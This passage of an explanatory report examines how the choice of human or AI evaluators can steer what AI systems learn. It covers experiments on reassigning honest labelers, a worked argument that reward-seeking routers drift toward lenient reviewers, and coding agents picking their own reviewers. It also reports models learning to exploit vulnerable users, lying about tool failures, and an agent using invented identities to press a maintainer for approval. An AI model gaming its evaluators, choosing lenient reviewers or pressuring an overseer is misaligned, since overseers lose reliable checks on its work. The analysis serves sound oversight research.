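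More ratings also help, because a few careless errors should matter less as the number of labelers grows. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which labelers judged whether one sentence follows from another. Disagreement persisted as the number of ratings grew, and noise alone could not explain it, even though this task seems far less a matter of taste than judging offensiveness.

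Deliberate deception is hard to catch with any of these tests. A saboteur who always picks the worse answer is consistent, and a contractor who pastes in a chatbot's work can supply plausible reasons. Catching them requires evidence about how they did the work, such as their speed. The contractors who check for AI use on OpenAI's projects are told to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. This kind of evidence is fairer to dissenters than an agreement score because it does not depend on which answer a person gave.

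Statistical methods can separate error from dissent when there are enough labelers from each group. The method in *NUTMEG* (2025) allows a majority and a minority to have different true answers to the same question. In simulations, it recovered most of the true answers for both groups, even though the minority had supplied only about a quarter as much data. The paper shows that standard models of rater quality can misclassify this kind of systematic disagreement as poor work. But as careless answers rose from none to 25% of the data, NUTMEG's accuracy for the minority fell by an average of 4.22%, and some items had too few minority labelers to tell dissent from carelessness. Screening labelers by agreement beforehand makes this problem worse, because the few dissenting answers that remain look like isolated mistakes.

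## Assigning honest labelers so that a model learns different judgments

A company could keep every labeler, dissenters included, give all of them the same amount of work, and still skew its training data by choosing who rates what. Liu and colleagues call this feedback gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party. *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues, 2019) had already applied the word to networks that determine whose voting intentions each voter can see.

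The opportunity exists because labelers usually judge only a fraction of the items. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which presents a method for comparing AI judges with human ones, says it is very common for each person in a dataset to label only a few items. According to *DICES Dataset*, most labeling tasks use three to five raters per conversation.

In Liu, Guo and Conitzer's example, Alice and Bob each have time to judge one of two chatbot responses, one about health and the other about politics. Past ratings suggest that Alice is more likely than Bob to call a health response unsafe, and that Bob is more likely than Alice to call a political one unsafe. Alice starts with the political response and Bob with the health one, and then the selector swaps their assignments.

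Suppose Alice would call the health response unsafe with probability 80% and the political one with probability 30%, while Bob's probabilities are 40% and 70%. If Alice judges the political response and Bob judges the health response, they give 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 unsafe labels on average. If they swap, they give 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. Both answer honestly in either case. Each person still judges one response, each response still gets one judgment, and the demographic counts stay the same if Alice and Bob belong to the same group. Someone who checked only those counts would not detect the swap.

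### What the selector maximises

Liu and colleagues give the selector strict limits. Each person judges a fixed number of items, and each item gets a fixed number of judgments, including a fixed number from each demographic group where quotas apply. The selector can see past judgments and the content of the new items, but it must commit to an assignment before anyone judges them.

The selector predicts the rating ŷ that each person i would give each item p. It then picks the assignment within the limits that has the largest total predicted rating, Σ m ŷ, where m is 1 if that person judges that item and 0 otherwise. To steer ratings downwards, it picks the assignment with the smallest total. The researchers average the chosen people's real judgments and train a separate model on those averages. This model is given only the content of the items, not who judged them.

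To predict a rating, the selector estimates how people in general would rate the item's content, then adjusts for the individual. The adjustment depends on how far the person's ratings of similar past items departed from the general estimate, and it shrinks towards zero when there are few such items. If someone rated one nearly identical item 0.4 higher than the general estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, the selector adds about 0.2 to its prediction. With ten such items, it adds about 0.36.

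The swap also shows why fixed workloads make a labeler's general harshness useless to this selector. Suppose Alice becomes 10 percentage points more likely to call anything unsafe. The expected number of unsafe labels rises by 0.1 whichever response she judges, to 0.8 before the swap and 1.6 after it, so swapping still gains 0.8. More generally, any prediction splits into a part for the person, a part for the item and a remainder for that particular pairing:

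u_ip = a_i + b_p + e_ip

The total includes each person's part once for each judgment they make and each item's part once for each judgment it receives. The limits fix both counts, so these parts add up to the same amount under every permitted assignment. Only the remainders e_ip can make one assignment better than another, so the selector has to exploit how each person's judgments vary with content.

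However, fixed workloads protect only the total. A selector could still send generous labelers to the health responses and strict ones to politics in order to make a model lenient about health alone. The experiments steer all scores up or all down, so they do not test this narrower aim.

### Steering a chatbot safety model

A simulation of this kind needs people who have already judged far more items than the selector will assign them. The researchers can then pick any assignment and look up each person's answers. In the smaller part of *DICES Dataset*, 104 people in the US each judged the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an undesirable reply. The raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a rater's judgment counted as "unsafe" if they answered "yes" to any of them. About 33% of the judgments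 were "unsafe", just over 60% were "safe", and the rest were "unsure".

Liu and colleagues used 100 of these conversations as history, 104 for training and 146 for testing. Each person judged three training conversations, and each conversation had three judges, with quotas for gender. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, to estimate the probability that a conversation is unsafe, and it flagged any conversation above 50%. They compared the steered model with models trained on neutral assignments, which were made under the same limits but without using people's past judgments.

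They repeated this with a second split of the 350 conversations. They also ran two designs on the larger part of the dataset, using 144 people from the US and India. One design used three judgments per person and the other used nine. The table gives the change in the share of test conversations that the model flagged as unsafe when the selector steered upwards, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

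| Design | Judgments collected | Against six neutral assignments | Against the original two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 conversations, first split | 312 | +63.1 (48.5 to 76.7) | +56.7 (43.8 to 67.4) |
| 350 conversations, second split | 312 | +5.0 (0.05 to 12.7) | +5.0 (0.6 to 11.2) |
| 990 conversations, smaller design | 432 | +8.9 (5.0 to 13.1) | +9.6 (5.6 to 14.2) |
| 990 conversations, larger design | 1,296 | +6.1 (−2.6 to 14.1) | −5.5 (−17.0 to 3.6) |

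In the first split, a change in the labels produced a much larger change in flags. The steered assignment collected 137 unsafe judgments out of 312, or 44%, compared with an average of 35% for the original two neutral assignments. The share of conversations flagged was 72% with the steered assignment and 16% with the neutral two. Flags depend on a 50% cutoff, so a moderate rise in scores can push many conversations over it at once. The steered model flagged two-thirds of the conversations that the reference judgments marked as safe.

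The same cutoff can hide steering. When the selector steered downwards in the second split, the model's average estimated probability that a conversation was unsafe fell by about 10 percentage points, but no flags changed because the neutral models had not flagged anything.

The second split may be unusual. Two further splits of the same 350 conversations gave rises of 50 and 37 points over their original neutral assignments. A different language model, Mistral-7B, showed a rise of 37 points on the first split and 2 on the second. The 5-point result also depends on how its interval is calculated, since another standard method gives −1.4 to 11.5, which includes zero.

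The largest design provides no clear evidence that steering worked. Its estimate changed from −5.5 to +6.1 almost entirely because the researchers compared the steered model with a different set of neutral models. Switching from one neutral assignment to another changed nearly as many judgments as steering did. Models trained on different neutral assignments disagreed with each other on 13.3% of the test conversations and with the steered model on 14.8%.

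The researchers also ran the models from the two larger-dataset designs on 4,096 question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, a separate safety dataset. Compared with the original neutral models, steering raised the share of flagged answers by 6.5 percentage points in the smaller of the two designs. In the larger one, it lowered the share by 7.7 points, the opposite of the selector's goal. The interval for that change, −14.6 to −3.4 points, excludes zero.

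### Steering a road-hazard model

The video results are more consistent. For *Road Hazard Stimuli*, Song, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2024) had 48 people rate how hazardous 1,356 brief driving clips looked. The raters agreed closely, which should leave a selector less room to change what a model learns than a question about offensive speech would. Liu and colleagues used 288 clips as history and another 288 for training. Each person rated 18 of the training clips and three people rated each clip, for 864 ratings. They used no demographic quotas.

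The shifts of about 3.5 points out of 100 in either direction came from ConvNeXt, an image model scored on 588 test clips. The 95% intervals were 2.43 to 4.85 points for upward steering and 2.57 to 4.43 for downward steering. The share of clips scoring above 50, which the researchers treat as high-hazard, rose by 12.5 percentage points with upward steering and fell by 9.5 with downward steering. A second image model, ResNet, shifted by 5.28 and 3.72 points, but the ConvNeXt results deserve more weight because ResNet predicted hazard less accurately than always guessing the average past rating.

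Nearly all of the skew in the labels carried over to the models' scores. Ratings collected under the upward assignment averaged 7.41 points higher than those under the downward assignment. After training, the two models' scores differed by 7.04 points on clips that were in neither the history nor the training set.

The downward-steered model was also almost as accurate overall as the neutral ones. Its mean squared error, on ratings scaled from 0 to 1, was 0.0424, compared with 0.0419 for the neutral models and 0.0485 for the upward-steered model. With six raters per clip, its error was slightly lower than theirs. But with three raters, it missed 86% of the high-hazard clips, while the neutral models missed 66%. A company that looked only at average error would have had little reason to suspect the assignment.

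### Which part of a labeler's history matters

If the selector works by predicting how individuals will rate, it should fail when it has the wrong person's history. The researchers tested this by swapping labelers' past ratings when assigning them, while still training the model on the chosen labelers' actual answers. On the road videos, correct histories moved scores 4.83 points further than swapped ones when the goal was to raise them, and 4.19 points further when the goal was to lower them. In the first chatbot split, the model trained with swapped histories flagged about 1% of conversations, while the one trained with correct histories flagged 72%.

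Swapping histories misstates both how harsh each person is in general and which content they are harsh about. A narrower test left each person's history in place but shuffled which clips received their unusually high or low ratings. The shuffled histories still showed who tended to rate above the average, but no longer showed what prompted it. The gap between upward- and downward-steered models fell from 7.04 points to −0.23, with an interval from −0.95 to 0.39. So the selector's influence came from information about what each person was harsh about, as the algebra predicts.

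Even a short history of a person's judgments can be useful to the selector. In the first chatbot split, the researchers kept the pool of past judgments the same but changed how many of them the selector could link to a named person. With 10 linked judgments per person, the steered model flagged 24% of conversations, and with 100 it flagged 72%. *DICES Dataset* reports a median time of two minutes to rate one of these conversations, so a typical labeler would produce a history of 100 in under three and a half hours. On the road videos, 16 ratings per person were too few for the correct histories to do clearly better than the swapped ones.

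### Rules that limit the selector

The most effective remedy was to let the selector make fewer of the assignments. Liu and colleagues filled half of the 864 road-video assignments by a public rule that did not use anyone's judgments, and let the selector fill the rest. With the same number of judgments, the gap between upward- and downward-steered models fell from 7.04 points to 2.76 (1.73 to 3.89), and for ResNet from 9.00 to 3.47. Some conferences use a related method, randomising part of their reviewer assignment.

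In both cases, reserving half of the assignments removed about 61% of the gap. Reserved assignments take up places in people's workloads as well as on panels, so they can also block pairings the selector would otherwise have made among the remaining places. A calculation on the chatbot data suggests that a better-informed selector would lose less of its influence. A selector with every answer in advance could make the share of unsafe judgments in the first split anything from almost 0% to almost 100%, a range of 99.7 percentage points. Reserving half of the assignments would cut this range to 49.8 points, and reserving three-quarters would cut it to 23.9.

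Content quotas are less dependable. Under this rule, the researchers sort items into groups with similar content and fix how many each person judges from each group. If the groups were health and politics, Alice would have to judge her one political response and couldn't swap it with Bob, but the swap might still be possible if the groups were long and short responses. The rule would also stop a selector from concentrating generous people on one subject if the groups matched the subjects.

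The researchers tested whether the grouping itself mattered by comparing real content groups with sham groups that had the same sizes and quotas but mixed up the items. On the road videos, the gap was 4.99 points with real groups and between 6.54 and 7.38 with three sham groupings. On the chatbot conversations, real groups did not reduce the gap. The gap in the models' scores was slightly larger with real groups than with sham ones in both splits, although the intervals included zero. In the second split, the gap in the share of flagged conversations was 24 percentage points larger with real groups, with an interval from 8 to 39.

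The labels suggest that this happened because sorting conversations by similar wording or topic had not captured what these raters disagreed about. In the second chatbot split, upward steering collected 52 more unsafe judgments than downward steering under the real groups, compared with 47 and 39 more under the two sham groupings. A company would therefore need to know where its labelers disagree before it could design useful quotas, and learning that requires data much like the selector's own.

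The researchers also tried to correct the models after training. They collected separate reference ratings for a set of clips and shifted each road-video model's scores so that its average on those clips matched the reference. This removed almost all of the difference in average scores, but a model with the right average can still score the wrong clips highly. After the correction, upward steering still raised the share of high-hazard flags by 5.6 percentage points, and downward steering still lowered it by 3.8.

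After a fuller correction, which also stretched or compressed each model's scores, steering had no clear effect on flags, but the intervals are wide (−5.3 to 3.9 for upward steering), so some effect may remain. The simple shift also made the neutral models miss more high-hazard clips, 78% instead of 66%. In the smaller design on the 990 chatbot conversations, a similar shift removed nearly all of the extra flags, but the steered model then missed 99% of the unsafe conversations. Recalibration also needs reference ratings from people the selector did not choose, or the correction could have the same skew.

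### How far honest answers can be rearranged

Besides the experiments, in which one selector worked from imperfect predictions, Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about what a selector could achieve in principle. They construct fixed rankings of three options, A, B and C, for 27 people. If everyone compared every pair, A would beat both B and C, and B would beat C, each by 15 votes to 12.

If each person makes only one comparison, with nine people for each pair, the selector can produce any combination of winners by choosing who compares what. It can reverse all three results, each by six votes to three. It can even create a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, although no individual has circular preferences. Everyone answers honestly and does the same amount of work. The selector could also produce any combination if each of the same 27 people made two of the three comparisons.

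The general theorem holds for three or more options. For each number of options, there is a group of people whose honest answers can produce any pattern of majorities, as long as nobody makes every comparison. This is true even when everyone has the same workload and every comparison gets the same number of answers, so equal participation cannot guarantee that the collected majorities match the group's real ones.

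The construction relies on close results. With nine people answering, a selector needs five dissenters to reverse a majority, so no assignment can reverse a preference that 23 of the 27 share. The selector also has to know everyone's ranking, and the theorem assumes that only direct answers count. If the company also inferred that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C, the assignment that reverses all three results could fail.

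Real data also limit what assigning labelers can achieve. In the smaller design on the 990 chatbot conversations, no permitted assignment could produce an unsafe majority for 30 of the 144 training conversations, because too few of their raters had judged them unsafe. Across the four chatbot designs, the researchers set 120 targets, such as reversing the majority on one conversation while leaving the others alone, and 29 were impossible.

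For the targets that were possible and required some change, the smallest number of new assignments needed was never more than twice the number of answers a cheat would have to falsify to get the same majorities. A second theorem describes artificial cases in which the honest method takes far more changes, because each swap unbalances another labeler's workload and forces another swap. This did not happen in the chatbot data, where fixed workloads gave little protection against a selector that knew the answers.

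### Would this happen in practice?

All of these experiments reuse judgments that people had already given. Each person's past and current ratings came from the same dataset and covered the same kind of material, which makes prediction easier than it would be for a labeler who moves between projects or changes their mind over several months. The intervals account for variation between test items and training runs, but not for how the results might differ with another 48 drivers or 104 chatbot raters.

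On the other hand, a real selector might predict people better. In one task of the LeWiDi-2025 research competition, teams had to predict how a specific annotator would label a given item (*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, 2025). One team, Ignatev, Li and colleagues, reported in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) that large language models can do this effectively from examples in their prompt. These researchers want to preserve minority views that a majority vote would erase, but a selector could use the same predictions to decide whom to ask.

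Some methods already choose labelers by their history, openly and for benign reasons. In *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024) tested several on the larger part of the chatbot dataset. One sends each item to the available person who has most often given whichever label is rarest so far. Another picks the person whose labeling history least resembles everyone else's. Compared with random choice, the second method trained a model that came closer to the judgments of the worst-matched tenth of annotators (a distance of 0.370 instead of 0.453) but was further from the overall spread of opinion (0.142 instead of 0.100).

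No published evidence shows a deployed system steering its labelers in the way that Liu and colleagues describe. In 2024, van der Meer and colleagues wrote that most practical applications choose annotators at random, which prevents this kind of steering. It becomes possible when a company instead uses software that matches people to items by expertise or past performance. However, the selector in Liu and colleagues' experiments steered because the researchers set it to maximise or minimise the ratings. They did not test whether a system with some other goal would learn to steer.

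## Systems that come to favour lenient evaluators

A selector could also learn to favour lenient evaluators without anyone setting that goal. This argument assumes that evaluators differ in ways the system can predict, that the system can affect who judges it, that its reward depends on the verdict, and that nothing corrects its choices as they drift towards people who approve more. Under these conditions, training strengthens whatever choices tend to precede approval, including the choice of a lenient evaluator. The system does not need to plan to deceive anyone or even have a concept of leniency.

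### A router that earns reward for approvals

Suppose software sends each patch (a proposed fix to a program) to one of two reviewers, and 20% of patches are flawed. The strict reviewer approves 90% of good patches and 20% of flawed ones. The lenient reviewer approves 95% of good patches and 80% of flawed ones. The table shows the results if one of them reviews every patch.

| Share of all patches | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
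|---|---|---|
| Good and approved | 72% | 76% |
| Flawed and approved | 4% | 16% |
| Approved in total | 76% | 92% |
| Decided correctly | 88% | 80% |

The router starts by splitting the patches evenly between the reviewers and recording how often each one approves. After 50 patches each, the lenient reviewer has the higher approval rate about 98% of the time. A router rewarded for approvals then sends all the remaining patches to that reviewer. Compared with using only the strict reviewer, this raises approvals from 76% to 92% of patches and accepted flawed patches from 4% to 16%, so three-quarters of the extra approvals are mistakes.

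Giving both reviewers the same number of patches may not prevent this. The lenient reviewer is 5 percentage points more likely to approve a good patch but 60 points more likely to approve a flawed one, so a router that can recognise flawed patches gets the most approvals by sending them to the lenient reviewer. If it recognises all of them, 16% of all patches are flawed but approved, compared with 10% if it cannot tell flawed patches from good ones.

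If a router is rewarded for decisions later found to be correct, and all mistakes are found, it picks the strict reviewer, who is right 88% of the time, over the lenient one, who is right 80% of the time. But if only a fraction d of accepted flaws are found, and the rest count as correct decisions, the strict reviewer's score is (92 − 4d)% and the lenient reviewer's is (96 − 16d)%. The strict reviewer then scores higher only if more than a third of the accepted flaws are found.

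The result also depends on how common flaws are. If fewer than about 8% of patches are flawed, the lenient reviewer is right more often, because simple accuracy counts rejecting a good patch as heavily as accepting a bad one. If 2% are flawed, the router picks the strict reviewer only when a missed flaw counts more than four times as much as a wrongly rejected patch.

### Objections to the argument

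Approval records can mislead a router, because a reviewer who approves more may receive better work. Still, reviewers do seem to differ in how readily they approve work. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents in public software projects. About a third of their reviews were approvals. If everyone had approved at that rate, at most about seven people would have approved nothing, but 52 did, and another five approved everything. Some of the 52 may only have left comments, which the data count as reviews, so they weren't necessarily strict.

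People also change, which makes old records less useful. The reviewers approved 30.1% of the time in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second, when they also wrote fewer comments on the code. Over the same months, approval rates for human-written pull requests in those projects fell, so reviewers were probably not becoming more lenient about everything. Yu and colleagues think habit and a growing workload best explain the change, but they had no measure of code quality, and the agents may have improved. If habit is the cause, a router could make a reviewer more lenient by sending that person more of the same agent's work, which would increase the router's reward.

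The second premise, that the system can affect who judges, does not hold for ordinary RLHF. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model in training usually knows nothing about the labeler who will judge its answer. It can learn tricks that work on labelers in general but not on a particular person, and it cannot choose who judges. The drift argument therefore applies mainly to separate software that routes work to evaluators and learns from their verdicts, and to agents that can request their own reviewers.

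Reward may also not depend on the evaluator's verdict. A deployed agent's weights usually stay fixed while it works, so an approval doesn't change how it behaves later. But approvals can still shape the system if its developers use them to choose between versions. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), which discusses automated judges of medical AI, gives the example of developers who tune a system to the judge without retraining it, by writing a prompt in many different ways and picking whichever version scores highest.

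Something similar could happen if developers compared coding agents by how often projects merge their changes. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) found that among 9,799 pull requests reviewed by people, merge rates ranged from 54% for Devin to 71% for Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. When they examined 353 of the rejected requests by hand, only 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent, 31.2% had been closed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and the rest had no visible reason for rejection. A developer who always kept the version with the highest merge rate could end up favouring one that happened to work in more permissive projects, or one that was better at finding permissive reviewers.

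An evaluator may also choose between answers in a way that removes the benefit of flattery. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) models AI systems that gain when a human evaluator picks their answer over another's, which gives them an incentive to offer the answer the evaluator already leans towards. The paper constructs an equilibrium, a set of strategies that nobody gains by abandoning alone, in which the evaluator's way of choosing counteracts this incentive and the better-informed system gives only truthful answers. So a system rewarded for winning approval will not always learn to flatter. However, this protection depends on how the evaluator chooses, and a selector would remove it by replacing her with someone less careful.

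The last premise is that nothing corrects the drift. RLHF usually includes a partial correction, a penalty for moving away from the model's starting behavior. In their RLHF survey, Liu and colleagues write the goal as expected reward minus τ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's choices have moved from the original ones. Consider a router that starts with an even split and earns 1 point per approval. The best policy under this penalty sends a share σ(0.16/τ) of patches to the lenient reviewer, where σ is the logistic function and 0.16 is the gap in approval rates. That share is 83% when τ = 0.1 and 58% when τ = 0.5. It stays above half for any τ, so the penalty limits the drift but never reverses it.

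Flawed patches also cause crashes and complaints, which someone may trace back to a review. In the example, this corrects the router only if more than a third of the accepted flaws surface and count against it. Flaws that do not surface this way will be found only if someone looks for them. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* recommends that people review a random sample of the cases an automated judge did not flag, without seeing its verdict. It cites a mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. Applied to the router, the recommendation would mean that people it did not pick review a random sample of approved patches a second time.

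### Choosing teachers for what they reveal

A system can also use differences between evaluators to learn what people want. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* formalises this as a Hidden Utility Bandit. In an ordinary bandit problem, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and sees the reward from each choice. In the hidden version, the chosen arm returns an item, and the learner receives that item's value, or utility, without seeing how large it is. At any step, the learner can instead pay a teacher to compare two items. It tries to collect as much utility as possible, with later utility counting for less.

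In the paper's main example, a system recommends conferences to a PhD student. The student values application papers at 8, benchmark papers at 5 and theory papers at 1. ICLR offers 80% application papers and 20% theory papers, for an average of 6.6. ICML offers 20% application papers and 80% benchmark papers, for an average of 5.6. If the student valued application papers at only 6, ICML would have the higher average, 5.2 to 5.0. So the system has to learn how much more the student values application papers, not just that the student prefers them.

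Each teacher has a rationality parameter β, which determines how strongly the gap between two items' utilities affects the teacher's choice. Some reward models also use β to represent each labeler's reliability. A teacher with β = 0 answers at random, and one with a very high β almost always picks the better item.

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) showed that the most reliable teacher is not always the most useful one. A teacher who never makes mistakes always picks application papers when they are better, whether by 1 point or by 3. A teacher with a rationality parameter of β = 0.5 picks them 62% of the time if the gap is 1 and 82% if it is 3, so the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of the gap. A learner that always consulted the most rational teacher did worse than one that chose the teacher expected to improve its estimates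 most.

The later paper's learner keeps a probability for each possible set of utilities and simulates future steps to decide whether to ask a question, and whom to ask. The researchers tested it on 20 versions of the conference task, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps on each. They compared it with simpler learners that gathered information at random for their first 50, 100 or 200 steps, always asked the same teacher, and then stuck with whichever conference looked best. All the learners usually found the best conference, but the active learner earned more utility on average and estimated the papers' values more accurately.

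Its advantage over a version with randomly chosen teachers partly reflects the task. The three teachers were professors with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. The second would prefer an application paper to a benchmark paper only 50.75% of the time. Random selection therefore sent about two-thirds of the questions to professors whose answers were almost random. Choosing teachers would probably help less if the pool were more reliable.

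This learner has no reason to seek out lenient teachers, because it gets no reward for their answers, which are useful only if they help it find arms with high utility. In the example of the two patch reviewers, a patch has a 20% chance of being flawed before review. Approval by the strict reviewer lowers that chance to about 5%, while approval by the lenient one lowers it only to about 17%. A system whose goal is to identify sound patches should therefore normally ask the strict reviewer, but it should avoid that reviewer if its goal is to get approvals.

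Evaluation can still reduce a system's reward in the short run. In the paper's second example, the arms are two COVID-19 vaccines and no vaccine, and the teachers are tests that vary in accuracy and price. A learner that chose arms at random and never paid for a test earned slightly more on average than the active learner. But it never found out which vaccine worked best, which was one of the aims of the trial.

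### When a system misjudges its teachers

The learner uses β to turn a teacher's answers into values. If a teacher prefers one item with probability p, the utility gap is ln(p/(1 − p))/β. Suppose a teacher with β = 0.5 compares application papers with benchmark papers and picks application papers 82% of the time. With the correct β, the learner infers a gap of 3. If it wrongly believes that β is 1.5, it infers a gap of 1. Even if it knows the gap between benchmark and theory papers exactly, it now ranks ICML above ICLR and recommends the wrong conference. More answers from the same teacher only make the learner more certain of the wrong gap. Barnett and colleagues prove that a learner's estimates converge on the truth, but only for a learner that knows every teacher's β in advance.

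*Active teacher selection for reward learning* shows how to estimate β from teachers' answers. Every teacher compares the same two items, and a teacher who picks the worse one with probability P gets a score of ln(1/P − 1). These estimates were fairly accurate in simulations with two teachers. But the method requires someone to know which item is worse, and the choice of test items can favor lenient evaluators. Suppose a company tests the two patch reviewers only on good patches. The lenient reviewer errs 5% of the time and scores 2.94, while the strict one errs 10% of the time and scores 2.20. On flawed patches, the strict reviewer would score 1.39 and the lenient one −1.39, which is worse than guessing.

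β measures random error, so no single value of it describes a lenient reviewer. The Hidden Utility Bandit assumes that all teachers share the same true values and differ only in how reliably they express them. It cannot represent a teacher who consistently wants something different, or one who is careful about some mistakes and careless about others. Someone who consistently disagrees may look unreliable and be asked fewer questions, much as screening labelers by agreement can remove sincere objections. A system with an honest goal may therefore still choose evaluators unfairly. The paper warns that biased estimates of β could make a system consult some groups too rarely.

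### Adapting to evaluators without choosing them

The most direct experimental evidence that models learn to exploit differences between evaluators comes from a 2024 study by Williams and colleagues, which concerns a related behavior. They trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but some rewarded encouragement to do it.

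Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and to advise the others properly. It told them apart using clues in the user descriptions. In the main experiments, these clues suggested that the vulnerable users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to recognise, but the result held when the descriptions did not say they were gullible. Similar harmful behaviour, though not the 2% result, also appeared in larger models with up to 27 billion parameters.

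When 2% of users were vulnerable, standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) did not reveal the problem, because the trained model's average scores were no worse than the original's. Adding examples of safe behavior to the training data helped little, even when they made up 75% of it. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. But in one setting, where the chatbot had to book travel and the booking tool failed, the model stopped lying about the failure and instead tried to talk users out of booking.

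The model in these experiments did not choose its evaluators. Each user came with a fixed conversation, and the model adapted to that user. The researchers did not test real users, and they designed the feedback to reward harmful behavior. The results support one step of the drift argument, that training on approval can teach a model to recognize which people will approve of which behavior. Adaptation to 2% of users directly affects only conversations with those users. A system that could also choose its evaluators could use the same clues to have that 2% judge much more of its work.

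More recent work suggests that replacing human feedback with an AI judge might not solve this. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* lists several known preferences of AI judges, including longer answers, agreement with the user and output from their own model family. Training or selection can push a system towards any of these, so a selector could also favour an AI judge that shares its habits.

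### Who reviews the work of coding agents

Coding agents can sometimes choose their reviewers directly. In GitHub's system for running agents automatically on software projects, project owners can let an agent add reviewers to a pull request, up to three by default, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*. Owners can restrict the choice to a list of named people or teams. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains that the agent only submits a request, which a separate job with its own permissions carries out. This stops the agent from exceeding its limits, but it can still request whichever permitted reviewer is most likely to approve.

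Code-ownership rules can limit this choice. Many projects have a CODEOWNERS file that lists the people responsible for each part of the code, and a project can require their approval for changes to those parts. An agent that could edit this file could appoint its own reviewers, so GitHub's system blocks such edits by default. But an agent still chooses which files to change. If it could fix a bug in either of two places with different owners, the choice of where to fix it would determine whose approval it needed.

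Port's reviewer-assignment agent also reads the CODEOWNERS file, but only to avoid asking the same people twice. It must never pick whoever wrote the change. Its instructions name specific criteria, such as who has edited a file most, so someone could check whether the agent followed them much more easily than if it had been told to find "a suitable reviewer".

Other rules restrict whose approval counts. GitHub's Copilot agent asks for a review from the person who gave it the task. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if the project requires approvals, that person's approval does not count, so somebody else must approve. This excludes the person with the most obvious interest in accepting the work but does not determine who the other reviewer is.

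Rules against self-approval can also miss close connections between accounts. Port's guide explains that GitHub attributes an agent's reviews to the account whose access token it uses, so an agent using a developer's token can't approve that developer's changes. The guide therefore recommends giving the agent a separate account, which also makes clear who did what. The agent can then approve low-risk changes written by the developer who set it up.

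An agent may not need a lenient human if an AI's approval is enough. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can let Copilot's approval count towards the number of approvals required. The option is off by default, and administrators can limit which files it covers. GitHub's system for running agents also lets them request Copilot as a reviewer. If a project enabled both without further limits, an agent might be able to get a required approval without asking a person.

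AI already does much of the reviewing of AI-written code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in public projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Of the rest, 59% were reviewed only by AI, 10% only by people and 31% by both, so people reviewed about 16% of the total. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) call it "closed-loop AI review" when AI agents both write and review a change, even if a person also reviews it.

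In projects that had pull requests from both agents and humans, people reviewed 30% of the agents' and 31% of the humans', so the figures above don't show that people neglect agents' work in particular. The content of the reviews differed more. About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests gave instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on pull requests written by people. These instructions may improve the code, but they are not an independent judgment of it.

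Evidence on how closely people examine agents' code is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* summarises a study of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. However, Peralta and colleagues inspected 364 merged pull requests and found no visible revision after feedback, and no changes by a reviewer, in 79% of them. Some of these may have been good enough to accept immediately. But GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* cites research in which agents' code contained more duplication and more maintenance problems than human code, while reviewers felt better about approving it. Approval may therefore be a poor measure of quality even when nobody has influenced the choice of reviewer.

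None of these studies recorded who else could have reviewed each change, or whether the agent requested the actual reviewer, so they cannot show whether agents favour lenient reviewers. A limited search of research papers found no case of a deployed system learning to choose lenient human evaluators.

An agent has, however, tried to influence an evaluator who was already in place. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent used invented identities to press a software maintainer to approve its code, and the maintainer refused. The institute had switched off some safeguards for the test, and it could not determine how far the agent believed the scenario was fictional.

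## Manipulating automated reviewer assignment in peer review

Even when a selector has no stake in a verdict, the people it serves can steer its choice of panel if they supply the information it uses. This happens at large computer-science conferences, where software matches papers to reviewers and many reviewers are also authors who want their own papers accepted. For the first phase of its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had to match 22,495 papers to a pool of 24,854 reviewers.

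### How conferences match papers to reviewers

For each paper and reviewer, the software computes a similarity score, which estimates how well the reviewer's expertise and interests fit the paper. Part of the score comes from comparing the submission's text with that of each of the reviewer's past papers and taking either the average or the highest result. For this comparison, several leading machine-learning conferences use SPECTER, a neural network that converts a paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that related papers have similar lists.

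The other main part comes from bids, in which reviewers look through the submissions and state how much they want to review each one. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026*, explain how that conference combined the two. If t is the text score, between 0 and 1, the similarity score is

S = t^b

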